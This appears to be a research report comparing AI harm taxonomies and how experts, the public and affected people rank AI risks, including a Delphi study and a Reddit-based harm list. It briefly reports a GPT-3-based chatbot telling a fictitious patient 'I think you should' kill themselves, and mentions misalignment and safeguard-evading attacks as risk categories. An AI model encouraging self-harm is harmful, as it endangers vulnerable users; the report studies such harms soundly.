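# Whose judgments of risk should set priorities in AI harm taxonomies

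## What an AI harm taxonomy is and how it sets priorities

An AI harm taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm that artificial intelligence systems cause or could cause, with a definition for each kind. Companies, regulators and researchers use these lists to decide what to look for. A developer may use one as a checklist before releasing a product, an auditor may base an inspection on its headings, and a researcher may search it for problems that nobody is working on. Dozens of these lists exist, nearly all less than six years old, and their contents differ a good deal.

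Writers in this field use some terms loosely. In this report, a harm is a setback to someone's interests that has already happened, as when an applicant loses a job because screening software marked her down for being a woman. A risk is a harm that might happen, considered in terms of both its probability and its severity. *Understanding AI Harms*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a similar distinction, calling an actual harm an "event" and a potential one an "issue". A severity scale is a set of described levels, such as minor to catastrophic, that lets people compare unlike harms, such as a leaked medical record and a broken leg.

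An evaluation suite is a collection of tests that measure dangerous or harmful behaviour in an AI system. The taxonomy usually comes first, and the tests are based on it. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, use hate speech as an example: once a taxonomy includes it, a developer can measure how often a system produces it, assess how much damage those outputs would do, and track progress towards eliminating them. A harm that is missing from the taxonomy will probably not be measured, assessed or tracked.

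Three groups come up throughout the subject. Experts are chosen for their knowledge of AI or its risks. They include AI researchers, who build and study the systems, and AI risk specialists, who study what could go wrong. The public is the general population as surveys sample it, and most of its members may never be exposed to a given harm. Affected people are those on whom a given harm falls or would fall, and many of them don't use the system. For example, a woman can be harmed by a fabricated sexual image of her without ever having used the program that made it. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising work that researchers had recently catalogued, noted that, according to several frameworks, generative AI poses a greater risk of harm to people who have never directly interacted with it.

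### How three taxonomies came about

Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced one of the most cited lists in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022). They began with workshops and discussions in which the company's researchers tried to foresee problems. They then checked for gaps by reading research in fields from computer science to gender studies, as well as policy papers, civil society reports and news articles. They listed 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and hate speech, leaks of private or sensitive information, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. They labelled a risk "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if there was none yet but it seemed likely enough to deserve attention. In a longer first version, *Ethical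 and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues wrote that responsible innovation needs dialogue with affected communities and the wider public, but they left most of that dialogue for later.

The MIT AI Risk Repository combines existing lists of AI risks. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI risk repository*, 2026) searched an academic database and seven preprint servers in April 2024, followed up citations, and asked experts what they had missed. Out of 17,288 records, 43 documents met their criteria. They added another 31 from recommendations received up to December 2025. The team copied 1,725 risks from these 74 documents, keeping the original wording as far as possible.

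Slattery and colleagues started with Weidinger's six areas, tried to sort the risks into them, and revised the framework wherever risks did not fit. Those risks mostly concerned the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, security weaknesses, and races between developers or failures of governance. After several rounds, the framework had seven domains and 24 subdomains. One reviewer classified each risk and consulted the team where that seemed necessary. Slattery and colleagues say that coding everything twice would have reduced the chance of error, and that they have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. They also classified the same risks by cause, recording whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether this is on purpose, and whether it happens before or after the system's release.

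The AIAAIC taxonomy starts mainly from things that happened, whereas both lists above start from what researchers foresaw or wrote down. AIAAIC is a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, drawn from an estimated 10,000 or more media, legal and research reports. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a working group of more than 25 volunteers who answered an open call, met at least every two weeks and decided by rough consensus. The group surveyed about 50 people, most of them users of the repository, consulted existing taxonomies and human rights charters, and showed a draft to experts at universities, charities and news publishers.

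The volunteers then tested the draft themselves. Between February and April 2024, they made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, measured their agreement using Krippendorff's alpha (a score on which 1 means perfect agreement), and revised definitions where they disagreed. The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm and 69 specific harms.

How far the public shaped this list is hard to tell. Members of the general public reviewed it, according to Abercrombie and colleagues, but nobody outside the working group had yet tested it, and 13 of the paper's 16 authors gave a university as their affiliation. The people hurt in those incidents come into it mainly through what journalists, courts and researchers wrote about them. (A taxonomy that other researchers built from Reddit posts gets nearer to first-hand accounts.)

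### Where judgment enters

A taxonomy's makers use judgment when they decide which harms to include, how finely to divide them, how to define severity, and which harms to rank first.

Inclusion rules determine which harms a taxonomy can list. Weidinger and colleagues covered only the operation of language models, which excluded the working conditions of the people who label training data. They also left out risks that depend on a specific application, giving a psychotherapy chatbot as an example. Their 2021 version excluded risks that depended on capabilities several years away, which was sensible when they finished it that summer, but several years have now passed. The malicious uses in their 2022 list are disinformation, help with malicious code, fraud, and surveillance and censorship, but not biological weapons. The AIAAIC group also chose to concentrate on near-term risks and documented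 harms, so the case for giving a catastrophe that has never occurred its own category is weak.

The MIT team excluded documents about a single sector or a single category of risk and, for lack of resources, anything not in English. A Portuguese study of how scheduling software harms delivery riders would have been excluded for both its language and its narrow scope. Even the broader documents that were included covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covered 20. Risks from interactions among many AI systems appeared in 7% of them.

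The size of the list also depends on how much its makers have read. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the repository held about 770 categories of risk at its first release in August 2024 and over 1,700 by December 2025. The team had added 31 frameworks in between, so the increase is not a measure of growing danger.

How a taxonomy divides harms into categories is less visible than which harms it includes, but it can matter a great deal, as the case of a chatbot that encourages self-harm shows. Weidinger and colleagues report that medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it answered "I think you should". They filed this under misinformation, in an entry on false or poor information in fields such as medicine or law. In the MIT scheme, the closest categories are exposure to toxic content,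 which includes encouragement to act, and overreliance on AI systems. The AIAAIC list puts self-harm under psychological harms, but its definition concerns people who seek out or share hurtful content about themselves. Suicide falls under loss of life, which is a physical harm. *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, one of the entries in Ai2's *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, makes self-inflicted harm one of only four top-level categories. A team with time to write only one test per top-level category would be sure to test for self-harm if it used this typology, but might easily miss it if it used Weidinger's taxonomy.

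How finely risks are divided also affects any attempt to judge their importance by counting them. In *The AI Risk Repository*, the preprint that preceded their journal paper, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tallied 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Exposure to toxic content made up 8% of the risks and unfair discrimination 6%, but only 33% of the documents mentioned toxic content, against 63% for unfair discrimination. Authors who care about toxic content may simply divide it into more separate risks.

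Severity is missing from all three taxonomies. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are. Other projects try to rate severity, at least for past incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* has 13 categories of harm with five levels each, from negligible to catastrophic, and a language model assigns the levels from reports of each incident. AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a similar tool, in which the model summarises an incident and identifies the harms, then rates their severity in a separate step.

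Machine ratings still depend on human judgment, because people chose the categories. Ten of the tracker's 13 categories come from an earlier CSET taxonomy, and the tracker's makers later added the other three: psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. Because the scale rates one incident at a time, it also misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

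The same entry in a taxonomy can also be serious in one setting and trivial in another. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) gives the example of false information, which may be a high risk when someone asks a model about politics and a low risk when someone is writing fiction. What counts as a serious loss of privacy is also different in schools, where, according to Kennedy and Vargas Campos, pupils need room to make mistakes in front of others and people accept more surveillance by those in charge than they would elsewhere. They conclude that the communities concerned have to rework general taxonomies for themselves.

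The last judgment is which risks to address first. An unranked list leaves that choice to its users, since nobody can work on 1,725 risks at once. CSET presents the analysis of harms as a way of directing resources to where prevention is needed most. The order matters more because of the work needed to act on each risk. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) set out to make a taxonomy usable for audits. They see the key difficulty as turning a listed risk into tests that can run, measurements, a calibrated severity and a grade that an auditor can defend, and they demonstrate the whole process on one risk, the leaking of personal information. Some work on ranking risks has begun, including a 2026 Delphi study of experts (an anonymous survey in several rounds, in which respondents see the group's answers and may revise their own). But Weidinger and colleagues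 had already raised an awkward question in 2022 about who gets to set the threshold at which a model counts as "safe enough".

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has to rank three risks: its model helps someone build a biological weapon, its hiring software discriminates, and its companion chatbot encourages a user to self-harm. Everyone agrees on the probability of each over the coming year. A panel of experts and a panel of affected people each score the severity of every harm, and the developer multiplies each score by the harm's probability. The numbers in this example are invented.

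| Harm | Agreed probability | Experts' severity | Experts' risk score | Affected people's severity | Affected people's risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon assistance | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 5 |
| Biased hiring software | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Self-harm encouraged by a companion chatbot | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |

The experts rank bioweapon first, hiring second and chatbot third. The affected people rank them in the reverse order, although the two panels did not disagree about any probability.

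Both panels also ranked the harms in the same order of severity, with the bioweapon first, self-harm second and biased hiring third. They disagreed about how much worse one harm is than another. Only the ratios between a panel's scores matter, because the units are arbitrary (doubling every score on one panel would leave its order unchanged). Self-harm is twenty times as likely as the bioweapon in this example, so the bioweapon ranks above self-harm in priority only if it is more than twenty times as severe. The experts scored it as 100 times as severe, and the affected people as 12.5 times.

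The difference between the panels' rankings therefore depends on the developer's decision to multiply severity by probability. If it had ranked harms by severity alone or by probability alone, the panels would have produced identical lists. The rankings also depend on how the taxonomy divides harms into entries. If biased hiring were split into three entries, for sex, race and disability, each with an equal share of the risk, the affected people's score of 6 would become three scores of 2, and each entry would rank below the bioweapon.

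The agreed probabilities are the least realistic part of the example. If the chance of bioweapon assistance were 0.016 instead of 0.01, the affected people's score for it would rise from 5 to 8, level with the chatbot, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the chance that precisely. Disputes about facts can therefore change the ranking, as disputes about values can, but the two need different remedies. Better evidence might settle whether the probability is 0.01 or 0.016, and some people may be better than others at estimating it. But evidence would not settle whether a bioweapon is 100 times or 12.5 times as bad as the self-harm, because that depends on whose values define severity. Who has the right to decide is a separate question, since someone can be good at estimating probabilities without having the authority to choose for others.

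Even the column for affected people depends on a choice of whom to include, because each harm affects different people. Biased hiring harms job applicants, the chatbot harms its users and their families, and a biological weapon could harm almost anyone. If the developer had drawn its panel mostly from job applicants, the severity scores might have been quite different.

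## How experts are asked to rank AI risks

Experts who rank risks in a meeting tend to defer to senior colleagues and to the apparent majority view. A single survey avoids this, but experts may then disagree only because they read a definition differently. The Delphi method is meant to address both problems by having experts answer anonymously over several rounds. They also explain their answers, so that others can consider the reasoning before revising their own.

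Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to ask 272 experts about the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository's makers had been unable to capture how likely or severe its risks were, and some of them, including Slattery and Saeri, went on to run this study. Earlier surveys of AI researchers had mostly asked about the danger from AI as a whole, which is little help to someone choosing between risks.

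### The panel

The team defined an expert as anyone with substantial knowledge, professional experience or research relating to AI harms. To qualify, an applicant needed either two years in a relevant job (such as at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a policy think tank) or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 who qualified, 228 met both conditions.

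The organisers invited 826 people who were in their own database or recommended by other participants, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than those who don't.

Panel members came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Three members were in Latin America or the Caribbean, and two were in Africa. Men made up 68% of the panel. More than two-thirds of those who gave their type of employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies. Saeri and colleagues describe the panel as AI risk specialists, although it also included some AI researchers.

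Exposure to harm from AI was not a criterion for joining the panel. A delivery rider whose hours depend on an algorithm, or a job applicant wrongly rejected by screening software, could have joined only with the same credentials as everyone else. AI systems have probably harmed some panel members too, but those members were not chosen for that reason.

### The questions

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them. In the later rounds, participants saw histograms of the group's ratings, anonymous comments from other participants, and AI-written summaries of those comments. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers, so leaving a rating unchanged took no effort.

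Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about. As a result, 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm.

For each risk, the experts had 100 points to spread over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. Someone who expected modest harm but saw a small chance of disaster could therefore express both beliefs. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts. The team gave no more detail because it worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would sway the answers. Saeri and colleagues admit that different experts may therefore have imagined quite different policies.

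The severity scale describes each level in ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, money, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
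| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Many risks can do harm in several of these areas at once. For those risks, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to the study dashboard from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the project.

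A risk's mean severity is the average of the severity levels, numbered from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), weighted by the points an expert gives each level. If an expert gives 5 points to negligible, 10 to minor, 35 to substantial, 35 to severe and 15 to catastrophic, the mean severity is (5×1 + 10×2 + 35×3 + 35×4 + 15×5) / 100, or 3.45.

### The results

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

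| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

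The differences among these five risks are too small to support a firm ranking. The gap between first and fifth is 0.05, the same as if each expert had moved 5 of their 100 points up one level. Partly different groups of people rated each risk, so a gap that small could easily come from who rated which risk. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap. They show how much the averages might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't measure how close the averages are to the truth.

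The choice of measure matters more. Mean severity treats every step on the scale as equal, so moving 20 percentage points of probability from negligible to minor raises it as much as moving 10 points from substantial to catastrophic. A developer who cares mostly about the worst outcomes would rank risks by the chance of catastrophe instead. AI misalignment, meaning systems that act against human goals or values, would then replace false information in the top five. Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations cut the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% under business as usual.

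The finding that drew the most attention was that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. In MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warned against adding these probabilities together, because the categories overlap and one disaster could set off another. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the experts did not estimate a combined probability.

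The experts thought mitigations would help with every risk, lowering mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). Competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Planning for a world with sensible policies, rather than one without them, would therefore add environmental harm and unemployment to the list of priorities and remove competitive dynamics. However, environmental harm had the fewest raters of all 24 risks. It is also unclear why some risks fell more than others. The experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce, or the risks may have started higher.

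All these answers date from autumn 2025, before reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* mentions those reports.

### How the scale shaped the results

This scale puts $100 billion in losses at the same level as a million deaths, which, taken literally, values a death at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues did not propose this exchange rate, and they concede that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent (authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million). But because experts had to use the highest level that applied, a risk could be rated catastrophic for its financial losses alone.

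The $100 billion loss could be spread over the five years the question covered, so losses of $20 billion a year were enough. Several of the published comments use that annual figure, though they are anonymous and several could come from the same person. One says that AI-enabled scams already exceed it. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each spent a year out of work, this would count as catastrophic harm, even if society as a whole was flourishing. The scale describes a $100 billion loss as "economic collapse", but that is only about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output.

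The headline figures are hard to interpret because the published averages do not separate a 10% chance of a weapon that kills a million people from a 10% chance that five years of fraud will add up to $100 billion. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, said in the press release that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of this size as intolerable. That seems right for the weapon but is much less convincing for the fraud.

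The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey before the study, explaining their reasoning as they went, thought this was too low because some risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that every year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the severe level ending at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. One participant asked where to put such losses. With the original threshold, more than 18 risks would probably have been above 10%. Saeri and colleagues say that 10% is only a reference point and that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

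Other parts of the scale are uneven too. Widespread misinformation campaigns count as minor under democratic norms, the same level as a $10,000 loss, while nationwide disinformation counts as severe under toxic content. Almost any risk will exceed the lower levels, because the scale covers the whole world for five years and one death is enough to make a risk substantial. One expert gave almost no weight to negligible harm from overreliance because a lawyer who files a brief full of invented citations could easily cost someone $10,000. Since so few risks could stay at the lower levels, the means were likely to be close together.

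None of the scale's ten areas covers harm to AI systems themselves, so the team told experts to use the column on human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Many found this difficult. One thought it almost certain that the risk amounted to nothing, but added that if AI systems could suffer, the total might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. The scale's five levels stop at a million deaths, so they are poorly suited to recording such a belief. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts and caution against reading its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals as well.

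The experts also had to decide what counts as harm *from AI*. One gave the example of a statistical formula that estimates kidney function badly for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients could not get, it is hard to say how many of the deaths the formula caused. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on an online forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, raised the same problem by asking how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If they would change little, AI may have become associated with these dangers without adding much to them. The study has no comparison that would settle this.

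Finally, the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Slattery calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". The chatbot that encourages self-harm was hard to place here, as it was in existing taxonomies. One expert counted deaths from such self-harm under competitive dynamics, reasoning that competition leads companies to build chatbots that keep people talking. Another comment listed suicides linked to AI companions under loss of human agency.

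### Overreliance and the experts' top concerns

In a simpler question, the team also showed every expert all 24 risks, including those outside their expertise, and asked them to choose up to three that concerned them most. The answers were widely spread, with weapons and cyberattacks chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%.

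Some risks ranked much higher on the experts' list of top concerns than on the severity scale. Overreliance and unsafe use of AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came 8th among top concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's expertise may seem more prominent than they should, or that the experts may care about things the severity scale does not fully capture.

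If the first explanation is correct, the severity ranking is the better guide, since the people who know most about overreliance produced it. If the second is correct, the severity ranking places overreliance too low because of how the team built the scale. The averages cannot show which is correct, but there is some reason to take the second seriously. None of the Delphi scale's ten areas of harm covers psychological harm, dependence or the loss of skills, which are much of what people mean by overreliance. A person's dependence on a chatbot therefore counts for little on the scale unless it leads to an injury, a death or a financial loss. The makers of the AI Incident Tracker found a similar gap in their own list and added psychological harm.

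### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven types of actor were to each risk, and how responsible each type was for addressing it. Vulnerability meant exposure to the risk and sensitivity to its effects. Responsibility combined an obligation to act, the capability to act, and a role in causing the harm.

Affected people fall into two of these types: AI users, and "affected stakeholders", whom AI decisions or outputs affect indirectly. On a scale from 1 to 5, both had a median vulnerability rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. The median responsibility rating of affected stakeholders was only 2 or 3 for most risks, while that of general-purpose AI developers and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) was 4 or 5. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls this a "responsibility gap".

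The gap also exists outside AI. Passengers are the most vulnerable to a plane crash, but nobody expects them to inspect the engines. Saeri and colleagues make the same comparison and argue that AI lacks the enforcement, liability rules and mandatory standards that give aircraft makers a reason to protect passengers.

The experts did not all agree about responsibility. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that users should bear more responsibility than the manufacturer. Another rated governance actors as minimally responsible for fraud, reasoning that a judge is not responsible for the crimes that come to court. Saeri and colleagues regard disputes like these as mainly about values, whereas better evidence could in principle settle disagreements about who is exposed to which risks.

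The evidence on vulnerability consists of experts' beliefs about other people. One expert doubted that affected stakeholders were extremely vulnerable to AI misinformation, reasoning that they knew little and already believed false things they had seen on television. That may be true, but the people described had no chance to reply. The experts also did not rate how much say anyone should have in setting priorities. Affected people's low responsibility scores do not mean they should have little say, since a passenger who cannot repair a plane may still have a right to a view on how safe it should be.

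### What anonymity and feedback can correct

The comments suggest that the Delphi format led some experts to revise their ratings. One expert changed the rating for schools and universities from minimally to highly vulnerable to risks from interacting AI systems after reading other people's comments. Another raised some scores for competitive dynamics after coming to think that many severe scenarios start with companies cutting corners on safety. Anonymity also seems to have made it easy to disagree. One participant, who thought every actor was highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating".

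Participants can still conform to an anonymous majority. The histograms showed everyone the middle of the group's answers, and some people may have moved towards it because it was the middle. Agreement after three rounds is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never seen each other's answers. For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues called a result a consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a majority were exactly on it. Vulnerability ratings met this standard 81% of the time when the median was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable".

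The experts still differed sharply on severity because they gave different weight to catastrophe. In a summary of their comments on misalignment, some thought it could be "rapidly catastrophic" and others thought it implausible with current systems. Averaging the two groups' estimates may produce a probability that hardly anyone believes. Some misunderstandings also remained after three rounds. Some experts were still arguing over whether a user is "vulnerable" to an attack that targets an AI company's systems when the user suffers the consequences.

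Feedback between panelists is least able to correct errors that the whole panel shares, because nobody on the panel will object. If people who choose to study AI risk are more worried than others, feedback from colleagues who made the same choice will tend to reassure them. The rule that experts rate only what they know may add to the problem, since people may be especially worried about the risks they work on. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

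They suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on how to settle the question, might resolve some of the remaining disputes. They also propose changing the sampling to better represent different groups of stakeholders. Including people who have experienced a harm themselves would also require changing the entry rules.

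## How affected people are asked about AI harms

To learn the views of people without the credentials the Delphi panel required, researchers can read what those people have written online, survey them about hypothetical situations, or bring community members together to examine a system. Each method leaves out different people, and surveys tend to reach the general public rather than people affected by AI harms.

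### Reading what people have already posted

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) at Google and the University of Edinburgh searched Reddit for unsolicited accounts of AI harm. People post on Reddit mostly under pseudonyms, in forums called subreddits. The researchers labelled a few hundred posts by hand to settle what counted as an AI harm, then turned the definition into instructions for a language model. They used the model to find the 1,000 subreddits with the largest share of posts that met the definition. They then used it to screen 5.7 million posts made in those subreddits from January 2025 to June 2026, and kept 575,000. The definition covers worries as well as harms that have happened, but a hypothetical harm counts only if the poster is clearly distressed about it.

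The model built the taxonomy without starting from an existing one. It extracted short phrases, such as "API token leaks", from a summary of each post, merged those that meant the same thing, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The computing for the whole project cost about $3,500, so a regulator or company could afford to repeat it often.

Two researchers checked the filter by reading 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. Its precision was 70%, so roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it kept are probably not about AI harm. Its recall was 97%, meaning it caught nearly all the harm posts in the sample. But only half the sample was rejected posts, whereas the filter rejected nine posts for every one it kept overall. The published figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was about AI harm. If the same 2% error rate held for all 5.2 million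 rejected posts, the filter missed about 100,000 harm posts, and its recall was closer to 80%. This estimate is based on a single error, so the true recall could be well above or below 80%.

A model then assigned each post to one or more categories. In a test of 60 posts, 89% of the model's labels were correct, but the two researchers checking them agreed only 72% of the time before discussing their differences. Rowe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to vague posts and overlapping harms. The most common category was user frustration (45% of posts), followed by hallucinations and other inaccuracies (16%) and psychological distress (14%). Much of the frustration concerns paywalls and clumsy software, which the team considers a low priority for policymakers.

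The researchers also compared their list with the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. The list fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and did not cover 3: power centralisation, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights. The table gives the results for the five risks that the Delphi experts rated most severe, and for overreliance, which they ranked 20th.

| MIT subdomain | Experts' severity rank | Coverage in the Reddit list | Closest Reddit entries |
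|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Top three | Partial | Malware, political disinformation |
| Competitive dynamics | Top three | Partial | Misleading claims and hype from AI vendors |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Top three | Partial | Malware, attacks that get around a model's safeguards |
| Power centralisation | 4th | None | None |
| False information | 5th | Full | Deepfakes, political disinformation, invented facts |
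| Overreliance | 20th | Full | AI addiction and dependency, self-harm and mental health crises |

The Reddit list fully covers only one of the experts' top five, and some of the partial matches are loose. Vendors' hype is a small part of competitive dynamics, and the cybersecurity entries do not mention weapons development. Some people had posted about the missing subjects, but the model formed categories only for common subjects, however serious the rarer ones were. Concentration of power may also be missing because more than 70% of the posts describe harm to the writer, and it rarely harms one person in a single event.

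The list is more detailed where people deal with AI directly. It divides privacy into four subcategories, including the use of people's data to train models without their consent. Gig workers complain about unpredictable pay algorithms, and office workers complain about managers who impose AI tools that can't yet do the job. The list puts self-harm encouraged by a chatbot, which was hard to place in earlier taxonomies, in the same subcategory as severe mental health crises.

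The most unusual entry is grief when a company discontinues or changes an AI companion, which accounts for about 8,500 posts. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it permanently retired GPT-4o after temporarily bringing it back. One user thanked a model that had been "my companion for the last six months". The Delphi study's severity scale did not cover this kind of loss, yet Rowe and colleagues point to fairly simple remedies, such as giving advance notice and letting people keep a copy of their conversations.

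Some gaps in the MIT taxonomy may be smaller than they look. The team compared its list with the names and descriptions of the 24 subdomains, not with the 1,725 risks filed under them, and the overreliance subdomain already includes emotional dependence on chatbots. The 13 full matches may also overstate the agreement between the two lists, because the training data of the language model that named the Reddit categories probably included expert taxonomies.

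Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The team also left out comments and posts under 50 words, and did not systematically test how well the model handled languages other than English. The number of harm posts rose throughout the 18 months, but the team had chosen subreddits full of such posts at the end of the period, which would make some rise likely anyway.

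### Asking people what could go wrong

A survey can reach people who would never post about AI. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States. The Carnegie Mellon University team wrote 24 short scenarios, two for each of 12 ways generative AI can fail. Most were about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, and many came from real incidents. Each participant saw one scenario. About half read only how someone was using the AI, and had to say what could go wrong. The others also read about a failure and judged how likely it was. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

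When asked what could go wrong, 27.8% of people in the study described poor or unsatisfactory output, and 26.7% described hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, developers' collection and use of data, or a lack of openness about a model's limits, although the researchers had written scenarios illustrating each. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice failures in a system's output but are often unaware of those that begin earlier, when a company designs the system and gathers its data.

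These percentages may understate what people know. The survey asked for "something" that could go wrong, so a person who could think of five problems might have written down one. Most scenarios also cast the participant as Waso's user, which Li and colleagues suggest made people less likely to think of users as a source of harm.

The answers about consequences suggest that people can recognise data problems once they see them. In one scenario, someone asks Waso for the addresses of fun places nearby, and it gives out a real person's name, address, email and phone number. Participants who did not read about this failure worried most often about lost productivity, while those who did worried most often about the disclosure of personal information. The most common answer also changed in the other four scenarios about data collection or data quality. Each version of a scenario had only about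 20 readers, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, a survey that asks people to predict failures will probably understate how concerned they would be about data if someone explained the problem.

The sample leaned heavily towards people who use AI. About 93% had used a generative AI tool, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. Non-users mentioned data collection more often, and one wrote that generative AI is "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". People who avoid AI tools can still be affected by them, such as an illustrator who avoids image generators because they imitate her work, but the survey included only 63 non-users.

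The wording of a question also affects which harms people bring up. One survey asked about AI's impact on "you, people around you, society, and the environment". When participants explained their opinion, 11.6% mentioned environmental harm, almost as many as mentioned job losses (12.8%). The question's explicit mention of the environment may explain why this seems to contradict the Reddit results.

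In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let participants write the scenarios. They surveyed 295 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers from five ethnic groups and two age bands. Participants read descriptions of an AI system typical of the time and of a more capable one five to ten years later, listed possible uses, and picked the use that AI would change most. They described the harm that could follow if someone misused the system or it worked badly, who would suffer, and how serious the harm would be. They then imagined that nobody built the system, described the harms and benefits of not having it, and decided whether developers should build it.

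The harms people mentioned most often differed from those they considered most serious. Economic harm came up in 32.5% of answers about misuse and physical harm in 16.9%, but participants rated the physical harm more serious, at 6.7 on an eight-point scale compared with 5.4 for the economic harm. A taxonomy that keeps only the most common complaints, as the Reddit one does, can therefore leave out harms that people would rate as more serious.

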